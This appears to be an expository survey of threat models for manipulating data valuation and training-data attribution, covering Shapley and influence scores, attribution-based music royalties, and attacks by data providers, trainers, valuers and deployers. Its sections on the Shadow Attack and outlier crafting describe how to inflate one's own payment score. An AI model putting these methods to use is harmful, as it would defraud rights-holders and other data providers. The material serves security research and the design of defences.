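# Threat models for attacks on data valuation and influence-based machine learning

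## How training data is scored and paid for

Data valuation assigns each training example, or each dataset, a number for its contribution to a machine-learning model. This number often determines a payment. Data attribution estimates how much each training example affected one output of a model, or the model's loss (its numerical error) on that output. The two share most of their mathematics, and a method built for one usually works for the other.

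When payments or other decisions depend on training data scores, some people can gain by distorting the scores. A photographer earns more if their pictures score higher. A company that owes royalties on influential text saves money if the highest scores go to text it already owns. Someone who adds harmful examples to a dataset wants a cleaning procedure to rate them as valuable. Score manipulation means changing data, identities, reports or a model so that the scores no longer reflect contributions. Researchers study it using threat models, which specify the attacker's role, powers, knowledge and goal, and the checks that the attack must pass. Judging an attack requires knowing what an honest score measures and how it determines payment.

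### Leave-one-out value and the Shapley value

Let $V(S)$ be the performance, for instance the accuracy on held-out test data, of the model that a fixed training procedure produces from a set of data $S$. Let $D$ be the full training set, with $n$ sources in it. The plainest way to value source $i$ is to take it out, retrain, and see how much performance the model loses:

$$\phi_i^{\text{LOO}} = V(D) - V(D\setminus\{i\})$$

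The leave-one-out value of a data source is how much the model's worth falls when that source is removed. This measure undervalues sources that overlap. Suppose two sellers, Ann and Ben, hold identical data, and either copy alone is enough to build a model worth 1, while no data gives a model worth 0. Removing one seller's copy leaves the model's worth unchanged, so each seller has a leave-one-out value of 0. A buyer who pays by this measure would pay neither seller, even though together they supplied all the training data.

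*Data Shapley* (2019), by Ghorbani and Zou, rejected leave-one-out because it fails the conditions they set for an equitable valuation. They turned instead to the Shapley value, an older idea from cooperative game theory. A participant's Shapley value is their average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the participants could join:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\bigr]$$

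The term in square brackets is what source $i$ adds to the sources already present. The fraction in front is the share of the $n!$ possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

With Ann and Ben there are only two orders. When Ann joins first she raises the value from 0 to 1, and when she joins second she adds nothing. Her average is 1/2, and by the same reasoning so is Ben's. The two payments add up to 1, the worth of the finished model. (The split depends on how many sellers the valuer counts, which is what a seller with a second identity exploits.)

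The Shapley value is one of what game theorists call semivalues, which are weighted averages of the same marginal contributions and differ in how they weight groups of different sizes. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) compares the main ones. The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight, $2^{1-n}$, while leave-one-out puts all the weight on the subset that contains everybody else. Banzhaf also gives Ann and Ben 1/2 each, but in larger games Banzhaf values need not add up to the total. Shapley values always do, which makes them the natural choice for dividing a fixed pot of money. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes the Shapley value's rapid spread after 2019, notably in healthcare, and points out that it is the only value that satisfies a certain set of fairness axioms.

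The drawback is the amount of computation. Leave-one-out requires retraining the model roughly once per source. An exact Shapley or Banzhaf value requires training a model on every possible subset of sources, which means more than a billion models for thirty sources. In practice, valuers train on a sample of the subsets and estimate the rest, or use a formula that exploits the structure of a very simple model.

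### Influence functions

For a large model even one retraining per example is out of reach. An influence function estimates the effect of an example from a single trained model, with no retraining. Koh and Liang brought the technique, which statisticians had used for decades, to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Imagine giving one training example $z$ a little more weight in the training loss. The best-fitting parameters would shift slightly, and so would the loss on some test point $z_{\text{test}}$. The influence function is the rate of that last change:

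$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The rightmost term, $\nabla L(z)$, is the training gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest. Extra weight on $z$ pushes the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves. Multiplying by its inverse turns the push into a displacement, with the parameters moving farther in directions where the loss curves less. The test gradient $\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})$ then converts the displacement into a change in the loss on the test point. A negative result means that more weight on $z$ would lower the test loss, so $z$ was helpful.

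Sign conventions differ between papers, which makes scores harder to compare. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) flips the sign, so a positive score marks an example whose removal would make the model less confident in its prediction. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, also drop the minus sign and interpret the score as an estimated reduction in loss.

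A small example shows how the formula works and how it can err. Fitting a one-parameter model $\theta$ by least squares to the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 4 gives their mean, $\theta = 1$. With half the squared error as the loss, the Hessian is 1 and the gradient on the example 4 is $1 - 4 = -3$, so extra weight on that example would increase $\theta$ at a rate of 3. Each example carries a quarter of the total weight, so the predicted shift from removing the 4 is $-3/4$. The mean of the three remaining numbers is 0, so the true shift is $-1$, and the estimate has the right sign but is a quarter too small.

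The same shortfall also occurs in real models. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) fitted logistic regressions to five datasets of images, emails and sounds, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, and compared the predicted effects with the effects of refitting. Influence functions typically underestimated the change. The gap was widest where the model had many parameters relative to the number of examples, because removing one example then noticeably changes the Hessian, which the standard formula treats as fixed. Their rescaled version corrects for this change separately for each example, with little extra computation, and gives exactly $-1$ in the toy case.

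For a language model, the full Hessian would have billions of rows, so valuers use approximations. Two of these, TRAK and LoGra, recur in the literature on attacks. TRAK shrinks each example's gradient with random projections, then computes influence scores with a simplified Hessian that needs only first derivatives of the model. LoGra works one layer at a time, computing influence scores from compressed gradients with the Fisher information matrix in place of the Hessian.

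The memorization score has a different purpose. It measures how much more often a model labels a training example correctly when that example was in its training data:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[x_i \text{ correct} \mid i \in \text{training data}] - \Pr[x_i \text{ correct} \mid i \notin \text{training data}]$$

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. If models trained on a photograph label it correctly 95% of the time and models trained without it do so 15% of the time, its memorization score is 0.8. An ordinary picture of a cat scores near zero because models can learn to label it from other cat pictures in the data. Unusual examples score high, as do mislabelled ones, which a model can match to their wrong labels only by memorizing them.

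### From score to payment

A payment based on scores involves four roles. The data provider supplies training data, the trainer fits the model's parameters, the valuer computes the scores, and the deployer serves the model to users and owes the payments the scores imply. One organisation can hold several roles, and papers combine them differently. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a single "AI Developer" that trains the model and compensates a crowd of data providers. In *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026), one company trains and deploys the model, but an independent third party computes the scores.

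In the second arrangement, an author's book enters the training corpus. The company trains a language model on the corpus and offers it to the public, and a user asks for a passage of prose. The valuer receives the passage, the model that wrote it, and an authentic copy of the corpus. For a given word in the passage, the valuer scores every training example and picks the $k$ with the highest scores. Each of these earns an equal share of the money attached to that word, and the company owes the author for any that come from the book.

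This rule is top-k payment. Wang and colleagues, who borrow it from an earlier proposal for music royalties, give a practical reason for it: training is random and the scoring methods cut corners, so estimates of small contributions are less reliable than estimates of large ones. A rule that pays only the top scores avoids spending money on noise. The quantity at stake for each party is its compensation share, the fraction of the total payment that it receives. Over $m$ outputs, a party that owns the set of examples $A$ has the share

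$$c(A) = \frac{1}{k\,m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \bigl|\text{Top}_k(j)\cap A\bigr|$$

where $\text{Top}_k(j)$ is the set of $k$ highest-scoring examples for output $j$. With $k = 2$ and three outputs there are six paid places. A provider who holds two of them has a share of one third.

Under this rule, every example in the top $k$ places earns the same amount and the rest earn nothing, so a cheater gains as much by raising an example just past the cutoff as by raising it to first place. Because the number of paid places is fixed, one party can gain a place only if another loses one.

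Keating and colleagues measured how payments are divided when no one manipulates the scores. They trained a small model, NanoGPT, on twenty popular books from Project Gutenberg, treating fifteen as works whose authors were owed money and five as free for the company to use. The valuer scored 1,000 points in the generated text and paid for the top 1,000 training examples at each. The fifteen books' authors together received 72 cents of every dollar under both TRAK and LoGra. The company kept the other 28 cents, which went to the free books, so it has a direct financial interest in how the examples are scored.

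### How far attribution-based payment has got

The music industry has gone furthest in scoring and paying for training data. In September 2025 the Swedish rights society STIM, which represents about 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, announced what it called the world's first licence between such a society and an AI company. Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews that the licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users generate songs. Another firm, Sureel, traces the output back to the works that influenced it. In the terms used above, the songwriters are data providers, Songfox is the deployer, Sureel is the valuer, and STIM is the intermediary that distributes the money. STIM's *License for AI services* requires the licensee to use an approved attribution provider, which must determine which works influenced the generated music and to what extent. The licensee must then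 pass these analyses on to STIM.

Scores determine only part of the payment, though. STIM says it divides the compensation for training equally among all works in the licence, whatever their influence. It uses attribution to divide the revenue from generated music, but only where attribution gives a reliable basis. Otherwise, it divides this revenue according to how the AI service used the works in its training data. STIM calls attribution "a relatively new and untested method" and at first wants monthly analyses so that it can evaluate the technology.

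*STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, a statement from CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, describes a small launch with two start-ups and a deliberately limited repertoire. Developers must build Sureel's technology into the training process, according to a DeepLearning.AI article, *Sweden’s STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music*, so the licence can't be used to collect revenue from services such as Suno and Udio, which trained their models without that technology. This excludes a large part of the market. Suno alone had passed two million paid subscribers by February 2026, according to a post by its chief executive cited in NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026). The licence was also too new to offer any concrete example of a payment, according to the DeepLearning.AI article.

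Canada is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 SOCAN (2026), the country's society for songwriters, composers and music publishers, announced a collaboration with Musical AI, a company that sells attribution for AI-generated music. SOCAN recognised the company as an approved technology partner and named compensation as a future goal. The society calls the relationship exploratory in a SOCAN Magazine note to members, *SOCAN is exploring new technology to protect music creators*. The pilot starts with a selection of publicly available AI-generated outputs and is meant to test whether attribution is accurate and reliable enough to base payments on.

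Private deals take different approaches to payment. Sureel AI and Symphonic Distribution announced a partnership in July 2026 that lets independent artists opt in to revenue from AI-generated content. Klay, a start-up with agreements with the three largest record companies, has built its own attribution system, yet *Klay emerges from relative obscurity to announce AI music deals* expects it to pay per stream, as the labels have pushed AI companies to do. A per-stream rate can be combined with attribution, but it shows that the labels have bargained mainly over plays.

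On 10 June 2026 Warner Music Group (2026) announced an agreement to acquire Sureel, STIM's preferred attribution provider, and said that Sureel would continue as a standalone platform. STIM had presented its licence as based on neutral third-party attribution. Warner's publishing arm holds more than a million copyrights, so a valuer owned by Warner would differ from the disinterested attributor in Keating and colleagues' model, although nothing suggests that Sureel's scores favour Warner.

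Most of this evidence comes from the organisations' own announcements, which are a better guide to their plans than to their results. None of the announcements reports an amount paid to a songwriter based on an attribution score. For now, attacks on attribution-based payment would therefore mostly target systems that rights societies are testing or have just begun to use.

### Uses other than payment

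Engineers used data scores for other purposes well before the music licences. In data selection, they train only on the highest-scoring examples. In data cleaning, they discard the lowest-scoring ones, on the theory that an example scored as worthless or harmful probably has a wrong label or comes from a corrupted file. Researchers often benchmark scoring methods by how well they find such errors. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) used influence estimates to find examples that had been planted in the fine-tuning data of the language model Llama-3.1-8B to steer the opinions it expressed.

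Fairness reweighting uses the influence formula to estimate how each training example affects a measure of unequal treatment, such as the gap in error between two groups of people, rather than the loss on a test point. The engineer then gives more weight to the examples whose influence shrinks the gap. The formula still applies because, as Rubinstein and Hopkins note, influence estimates work for any smooth function of the model's parameters.

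Scores can also determine who takes part. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) imagine a consortium of hospitals that divides reimbursement according to how much each site helps a shared model detect rare conditions, and a marketplace that admits or expels suppliers based on their scores. These hypothetical examples show that someone who falsifies a score can gain membership or keep a bad example in a dataset, as well as make money.

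### Error without an attacker

Scores vary even when everyone involved is honest. Panda and colleagues trained a small neural network on images of handwritten digits in two configurations that differed only in the order of two images from the same class. One of those images received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later. Across repeated runs with shuffled data, influence functions, TRAK and TracIn, which follows gradients over the course of training, picked out inconsistent sets of influential examples. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) separates two sources of this noise. Retraining on the same data gives a different model each time, and the scoring method adds its own randomness, for example through TRAK's random projections. Averaging several independent runs of the method reduces the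 method's share of the noise but takes several times as much computation.

Other errors do not average out. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each fact. When a single document stated each fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When fifty differently worded documents stated it, fewer than a tenth of them appeared among TRAK's top fifty. Under top-k payment with $k = 50$, more than nine tenths of the money would go to documents that did not contain the fact, even without an attack. EK-FAC, a more elaborate approximation to the influence function, fell from 0.70 to 0.45 on the same test, while plain keyword search did well throughout. Yu and colleagues at least partly corrected the problem by changing the loss used to compute the gradients and counting only the highest-scoring words in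 each document, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. Keyword search had an easy task because the invented facts contained distinctive names, but a songwriter's influence on a melody leaves no such names to search for.

An honest valuer must also make choices that theory does not settle. The Shapley formula needs a value for every subset of the data, including subsets too small to train a sensible model on, and the valuer must decide what those are worth. Diehl and Wilson varied only the size below which a subset counts as worthless, up to a tenth of the dataset. On a credit dataset, this could change the median individual's payout by about five times the average payout, and some payouts by as much as fifteen times. Across all their datasets and the three kinds of choice they examined, between 2% and 5% of examples moved into or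 out of the bottom tenth, which a cleaning procedure would delete. A reasonable analyst might defend any of these settings, so an auditor who sees one provider's payout double cannot infer cheating from the size of the change alone.

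## What a threat model has to state

To establish an attack, researchers need to show that a score changed and say who could have changed it, how, and why. For data scoring, that description has five parts.

A threat model has to state the attacker's role in the process: data provider, trainer, valuer, deployer, or an observer who only receives results. It has to list every action the attacker can take, such as editing their own examples or adjusting a model's parameters. It also has to state what they can see of the data, the model, the scoring method and the scores when they have to act. The goal is the quantity they try to raise or lower. The checks are conditions a successful attack must meet, either because someone would otherwise notice it or because the attacker would otherwise give up something they want to keep.

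Apart from attempts to learn private data, the attacks on data scoring all have the same form:

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; G\bigl(s(a)\bigr) \quad \text{such that } a \text{ passes every check}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the attacker can take, $s(a)$ denotes the scores that result from action $a$, and $G$ measures how well those scores serve the attacker's goal. How well the attacker can solve this problem depends on what they can see, which does not appear in the formula. An attacker who never sees a score, for example, has to guess which actions raise $G$.

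Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) specify every part of the threat model in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*. The attacker is the trainer, who can see but not change the training data and the test set, and who can give the valuer altered parameters $\theta'$ in place of the honest parameters $\theta^*$. The valuer computes the scores honestly. The trainer wants to push chosen training examples into the top $k$ of the influence ranking. To pass the check, the altered model must be about as accurate on test data as the honest one. When searching for $\theta'$, the attack replaces this check with a simpler one, $\text{dist}(\theta^*, \theta') \le C$, which keeps the altered parameters within a distance $C$ of the originals so that accuracy stays similar.

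Without safeguards, many attacks are trivial. A company that wants to avoid paying authors can simply leave their books out of the training data. Keating and colleagues don't count this as an attack, because the company also gives up the books' value to it. They require the model to stay useful and to keep producing text characteristic of the authors. The independent valuer also has the authentic corpus and the model that wrote the text, so the company cannot relabel the corpus or submit a decoy model. These safeguards make the set $\mathcal{A}$ in the formula smaller.

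Threat models are most often ambiguous about what the attacker can see. Wang and colleagues describe a black-box attack by a data provider who can query the model but does not know its parameters. Keating and colleagues also call their attack black-box, but their attacker owns the model, knows every parameter, and cannot inspect or query the scoring method. A threat model for data scoring therefore has to state access to the model and access to the scoring method separately. It should also state the timing. In Wang and colleagues' setting, the provider supplies data periodically and can learn only from the previous round's model, so the attack depends on the next round being similar.

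Work on defences sometimes doesn't need to state what the attacker knows. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) calls a payment rule false-name-proof against a class of manipulations only if none of them ever increases the provider's total payment. Such a rule holds against those manipulations however much the provider knows. Work that demonstrates an attack does need to state the attacker's knowledge, because it has to show that a real attacker could find the profitable manipulation.

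### A general template

In *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) try to standardise threat models across machine learning by representing each one as a tuple of seven sets. They checked this template against papers on many kinds of attack, including 95 on fooling a model with altered inputs and 70 on detecting whether a record was in the training data.

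| Part | Options in the template | Example in data scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Eight roles, from data owner to client | A songwriter, or the company that trains on the songs |
| Objective | Degrading a model, copying it, inferring private data and others | Raising one's own payment, which the template does not list |
| Capability | Honest-but-curious (follows the procedure but uses everything visible) or malicious (may deviate from it) | A provider who studies their scores, or one who edits songs to score higher |
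| Optimisation | Adaptive (revises the attack after each response) or non-adaptive | A provider who adjusts next month's data after this month's payment |
| Knowledge of the model | None, black-box, grey-box (design but not parameters) or white-box (everything) | Black-box for most providers, white-box for a trainer |
| Interaction | No queries, one, a fixed number or unlimited | How often a provider can query the model |
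| Knowledge of the data | None, similar data, part of the training data or all of it, with or without true labels for testing the attack | A provider who knows their own songs and the genre of the rest |

The eight roles cover the stages from raw data to user. A data owner contributes raw data, and a data provider assembles it into training and test sets. A code provider supplies software libraries, a model provider supplies an architecture or a pre-trained model, and a model trainer fits the parameters. The model owner holds the trained model, the service provider runs it for the public, and the client sends it queries. In data valuation, the term "data provider" has a meaning closer to the template's data owner. The deployer corresponds to the service provider and often to the model owner.

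The template has no valuer, but Duddu and colleagues designed it to be extended. Adding a role means listing its capabilities, knowledge and access. A valuer sees the training data and the model, chooses the settings of the scoring method and reports the results. The code provider also matters in data scoring, because its default settings can affect payouts at every organisation that leaves them in place. For example, Diehl and Wilson found that opendataval, a software package for data valuation, ignores subsets with fewer than five examples by default, whatever the dataset.

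A threat model for data scoring must also state what the attacker knows about the scoring method and which checks are in place. The template's two capability settings are too coarse for data scoring. "Malicious" covers both a provider who retouches photographs and one who opens ten accounts, although a similarity filter might catch the retouched photographs and an identity check might catch the extra accounts. The five-part description therefore specifies exactly what the attacker can change.

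Asokan, who co-wrote the template, had earlier given a shorter checklist in *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy*. It
asks researchers to systematically identify potential adversaries and their goals, then their access to data and to the model, whether they follow the procedure, and how they interact with the model. Asokan answers "needs work" to the question of whether the field uses the right adversary models.

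### Roles, powers and collusion

One party can hold several roles, so a role alone does not determine what its holder can do. A company that trains a model, computes the scores and pays the royalties has the powers of trainer, valuer and deployer. In the attack that Yadav and colleagues propose, the trainer alters the model because a separate, honest valuer will compute the scores. A company that did both jobs could report any scores it liked without altering the model, unless someone else could recompute them.

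Data providers can also take part in the valuer's work. In collaborative training, several organisations, called clients, build a shared model without handing over their raw data. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*, point out that computing Shapley values in this setting requires retraining on many subsets, with each client supplying its own data every time. A client can therefore supply different data for a retraining run than it used to train the real model.

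Adversaries who collude gain capabilities but keep their separate roles. Duddu and colleagues define collusion as explicit coordination in which adversaries carry out one attack and use its outcome to improve another. One adversary might poison the training data so that the model memorises more, which makes it easier for an accomplice to work out whose records the data contains. Two adversaries who can only query the finished model can also help each other. In one experiment, an attacker tried to guess whether a model's training set of celebrity photographs was 45% or 55% male. Using models it had trained independently, the attacker was right about 70% of the time. Accuracy rose to 98% or 99% when an accomplice supplied copies of the target model extracted by querying it.

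An accomplice is useful only for providing what the attacker lacks. Duddu and colleagues note that someone with full access to the model gains nothing from an extracted copy. Similarly, a valuer who controls the scores has no technical need for a trainer's help.

In data scoring, an accomplice may give the attacker a motive but no technical help. Yadav and colleagues allow data vendors to collude with the trainer but assume that the vendors' data stays the same, so the trainer alone manipulates the scores. Suppose vendors split a fixed $100 and the trainer raises one vendor's share from 10% to 30%. The pair can divide the extra $20, which comes from the other vendors. Before the deal, the trainer may have had no stake in the scores.

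A seller who uses two names is not colluding, because only one person is involved. This may look identical to collusion to a valuer who sees only accounts, but it calls for a different remedy. Proof of identity exposes a person with two accounts but does not stop two real sellers from cooperating.

### What attackers want

An attacker's most obvious goal is to raise their own score, but what counts as success depends on how the valuer uses the scores. Diehl and Wilson give three measures of a favourable result for a group of examples: their total value, their rank, and the fraction that survives when a cleaning procedure removes the lowest-scoring examples. An attacker who optimises the wrong measure may get nothing. Moving an example from 50th place to 11th is worthless if the valuer pays only for the top ten, but it could matter a good deal if payment is proportional to value.

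An attacker can benefit just as much from lowering someone else's score. Zheng and colleagues assume that each client's reward rises with its own value and falls with the combined value of the others, so a selfish client wants to raise the first and lower the second. Shapley values have a fixed total, so any increase in one client's value reduces the combined value of the rest. Banzhaf totals can vary, so an attacker could raise its own value and the others' together without increasing its reward. Zheng and colleagues therefore add the condition that the others' total must not rise.

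A deployer's goal is to reduce payments. It can let any examples score highest as long as it does not have to pay for them, so it has more freedom than a provider who has to raise the scores of particular examples.

Some attackers want to distort a later use of the scores. In the fairness version of Yadav and colleagues' threat model, an engineer uses influence scores from a first model to reweight the training data for a second model. The trainer of the first model wants the second model to treat groups less equally and doesn't care which examples' scores go up or down.

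An observer may instead want to learn private data, for example through membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. This threatens a scoring system but is not score manipulation, because the observer can leave every score correct. Both buyers and providers may be observers. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) describes data markets in which the platform releases its valuations to buyers, who use them to decide what to purchase.

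### Poisoning and honest error

Ordinary data poisoning targets the model's behaviour. Duddu and colleagues define it as training a model on maliciously injected records, either to make it perform worse or to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers an output of the attacker's choice. An attack on data valuation instead aims to change the scores assigned to the data. A photographer who does this to inflate a payout has no reason to want the classifier to fail. The two attacks overlap when a poisoner has to distort the scores so that data cleaning doesn't remove the harmful examples.

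A poisoner can also use influence functions to find the most damaging records. This attack needs no valuer or payment, and it works only if the influence estimates are accurate, whereas score manipulation tries to make them misleading. Defenders use the same estimates to identify poisoned examples. *Delta-Influence* (Li et al., 2026) does this by transforming the data and looking for large drops in influence scores.

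Honest error is hard to separate from manipulation because both can produce the same numbers. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) studies how Shapley values change when the valuer's test examples contain noise or cover the boundary between classes differently, even though they come from the same distribution. These changes can occur without anyone cheating, but a valuer could also choose a noisy test set on purpose.

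Diehl and Wilson describe a case in which good-faith and bad-faith valuation are especially close. An analyst fits a linear regression with 100 variables to 1,000 records and shares out the resulting profit by Shapley value. The calculation requires models trained on fewer than 100 records, where ordinary least squares has no unique solution. For these small subsets, the analyst could switch to a regularised regression or treat them as worthless. Both choices are reasonable, and neither affects the final model. A bad-faith valuer computes the payouts under both and keeps the one that favours a friend, instead of simply picking one as a good-faith valuer would.

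No one can tell from the published scores which of these happened. The second case is manipulation because the choice depended on who would gain from it. A valuer who commits to the settings before seeing any scores removes most of the opportunity for this, but perhaps not all, since someone who knows the data well might predict who will gain.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a seller notices that unusual examples score well and offers only rare medical images, all genuine and correctly labelled. Researchers differ on whether this seller is an attacker. Wang and colleagues observe that outliers tend to be more influential, but they limit their attacker to small alterations of real data, so their threat model doesn't cover a seller who altered nothing. Burnat and Davidson define manipulation more broadly, to include choosing examples that exploit the valuer's test set.

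Whether a seller who chooses images to score well is manipulating the valuation should depend on whether the scores still reflect what the images contribute. If the images help the model recognise rare conditions, the high scores are accurate and the seller has responded to prices as a buyer would hope. If the seller has found out which cases the test set contains and picked images to match, that is manipulation even though every image is real, because the scores overstate what the images are worth for other patients. A valuer could distinguish the two cases by scoring the data again on fresh test cases from the same population. The seller's advantage should shrink only if the images were picked to match the original test set.

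This remedy does not work for memorization scores, which use no separate test set and measure only the model's behaviour on the example itself. Do and colleagues consider that a strength, because a definitive test set may not exist. But mislabelled examples also score high, so a seller of rare, valid examples may look much like a seller of mislabelled ones.

The other case is a company whose ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, lowers what it owes. Keating and colleagues show that further training on the authors' own books can do this, and a company has good commercial reasons to train on them. If the company doesn't know about the effect, it lacks an attacker's goal and the underpayment is an honest error. If it chose the training because of the effect, it is attacking the payment system. The procedure is the same in both cases, so an attacker can plausibly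 deny its motive.

A company could also drift towards low royalties without anyone planning to underpay authors. Keating and colleagues note that a company would normally see its own payments over repeated audits. The drift could happen if it kept trying training recipes and preferred the cheaper of two equally good ones.

Keating and colleagues put "attacks" in quotation marks and recommend testing payment rules under a "benign" threat model, in which authors, companies and users all pursue their ordinary aims and follow the rules. Asokan objects to the phrase "adversarial attacks" because there are no benign attacks, but ordinary conduct that loses authors money comes close to being one. The benign model seems right for designing a payment system, since authors lose the same money whatever the company intended. Intent matters more for deciding whether to penalise the company.

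### The attackers compared

The table distinguishes seven attackers. The first six rows follow, in order, the threat models of Wang and colleagues, Burnat and Davidson, Zheng and colleagues, Yadav and colleagues, Diehl and Wilson, and Keating and colleagues. The last row is based on the general definitions of Duddu and colleagues. Other work varies the assumptions within a row. For instance, the seller that Do and colleagues consider also alters only their own data, but does not know which memorization-based scoring method the valuer uses. In the most effective attack, the seller also does not need to know how the rest of the data is distributed.

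| Attacker | Role | Can change | Can see | Goal | Checks to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider who alters data | Data provider | The content of their own examples | Either the kind of data and the training method, or the previous model's answers to queries; never the scores | A larger compensation share | Alterations must be small enough to escape notice |
| Provider who copies data or uses several identities | Data provider | The number of accounts, how data is split among them, and copies or variants | No limit stated | A larger total payment across all accounts | Duplicate detection and, where available, identity checks |
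| Participant who cheats in collaborative training | Data provider who also takes part in retraining | The data used in retraining runs for valuation, but not the finished model | Their own data and the make-up of each retraining subset | A higher value for themselves and a lower total for the others | Few, because the raw data stays with the participants |
| Trainer who changes the model | Trainer, possibly colluding with vendors | The model's parameters | The training data, the test set and the influence formula | Higher ranks for chosen examples, or a less fair later model | Test accuracy close to the honest model's |
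| Valuer who chooses favourable settings | Valuer | How the scoring method measures performance | The data and the scores under each setting | A better result for a preferred group of examples | Each setting must be defensible and leave the trained model unchanged |
| Deployer who reduces what it owes | Trainer and deployer | How it trains the model further before release | Its own model and data, but not the scoring method or the scores | A smaller compensation share for authors | The model must stay useful and keep the authors' style; the valuer has authentic data and the real model |
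| Observer who learns private data | Anyone who receives scores, such as a provider or buyer | Nothing, if honest-but-curious | The scores released to them and any data of their own | Whether a record was in the training data, or what it contained | None beyond following the normal procedure |

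## Data providers who alter their data

A data provider who controls only the examples they hand over cannot change the model, the scoring method or anyone else's data, and must submit before any score exists. Wang and colleagues found that such a provider can still earn roughly two to six times their honest share, mostly with changes that people would hardly notice. Do and colleagues gave the provider even less information but did not limit how strange the altered images could look. Neither group ran its altered examples through a data filter, so how practical each attack is depends largely on how noticeable its changes are.

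### Two rounds of contribution

Wang and colleagues assume that a developer periodically retrains its model. In the first round, the developer trains a model on entirely honest data and deploys it. In the second round, honest providers add new data, the attacker adds a small batch, and the developer retrains on everything. The developer then scores every training example against a set of test points and pays for the 100 highest-scoring examples for each test point.

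Because the attacker learns only from the first round, Wang and colleagues make an assumption they call persistence. They assume that the first-round data stays in the training set and makes up nearly all of the honest data in the second round, and that the test points in both rounds come from the same distribution. They argue that language models and recommender systems often change this gradually. In their experiments, old data made up at least three quarters of the new training set. It is unknown how well the attacks would work against a developer who replaced most of its data between rounds.

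The attacker never sees the other providers' examples, the test points, the model's parameters or any score. They must start from real examples and may change them only slightly, because a developer would easily spot large or unnatural changes. To run the Shadow Attack, they must also know the training algorithm and have data from the same distribution as the developer's. The Outlier Attack only requires querying the first-round model and seeing its predictions.

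### The Shadow Attack

An attacker who can't see the developer's model can train imitations of it, called shadow models, to estimate roughly how a batch of data would score. Wang and colleagues trained 50 shadow models for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained each one on 5,000 images that the developer had not used, plus the batch the attacker planned to sell.

The attacker then adjusts the pixels to raise those scores. The compensation share is a poor guide for this, since it changes only when an example enters or leaves the top 100, and a tiny change to a pixel usually has neither effect. The attacker therefore maximises the total score:

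$$\max_{Z'}\; \sum_{i=1}^{50}\;\sum_{z\in Z'}\;\sum_{v\in V} \nabla L_i(z)\cdot\nabla L_i(v)$$

Here $Z'$ is the altered batch, $V$ is a set of test points that the attacker has collected, and $L_i$ is the loss under shadow model $i$. The dot product is large when a training step that lowers the loss on $z$ would also lower the loss on $v$. It is an influence function without the Hessian, so it takes much less computation. The attacker keeps the shadow models fixed and follows the gradient of this total for ten small steps.

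The attack still worked despite both shortcuts, which could have made it fail because the developer retrains its model on the altered batch and may use a more elaborate scoring method. The gains shrank only slightly when the attacker used a smaller network to imitate the developer's ResNet-18.

The data requirement is harder to meet. On MNIST, the attacker used 10,000 images from the same source to sell 100, and the developer had only 10,000 in the first round. Public datasets might supply enough digits or photographs of common objects, but few sellers could match the training data of a large language model. Wang and colleagues considered the requirement unrealistic for generative AI and tested only the Outlier Attack on text.

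### Why outliers score highly

The influence formula multiplies an example's training gradient by other terms, so an example with a large gradient tends to get a large positive or negative score. Gradients are large where the model fits badly. In the earlier example of fitting a mean to 0, 0, 0 and 4, the gradient has size 3 on the 4 and size 1 on each 0, so the outlier's score is three times the size of any other example's. The outlier is helpful for a test value of 2 and harmful for a test value of 0. Top-k payment pays for the helpful cases and charges nothing for the harmful ones, so a provider gains from an example with extreme scores in both directions.

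TRAK's score includes this effect explicitly, as a factor of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the example's correct label. Cutting $p$ from 0.99 to 0.50 makes the score 50 times as large if its other factors stay the same.

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured how far this concentrates the scores in *RelatIF*. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and listed the five most helpful training examples for each of 10,000 test images. Only 4,869 different examples filled the 50,000 places. The model gave these examples' labels an average probability of 0.511, a sign that many were mislabelled or unusual. Under top-5 payment, all the money would have gone to the providers of these examples.

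The problem is worse for language models because the gradient on a passage is the sum of the gradients on its tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), which introduced LoGra, points out that a few tokens with very large gradients can therefore dominate the passage's score. Keating and colleagues start from the same observation in their proposed deployer's attack.

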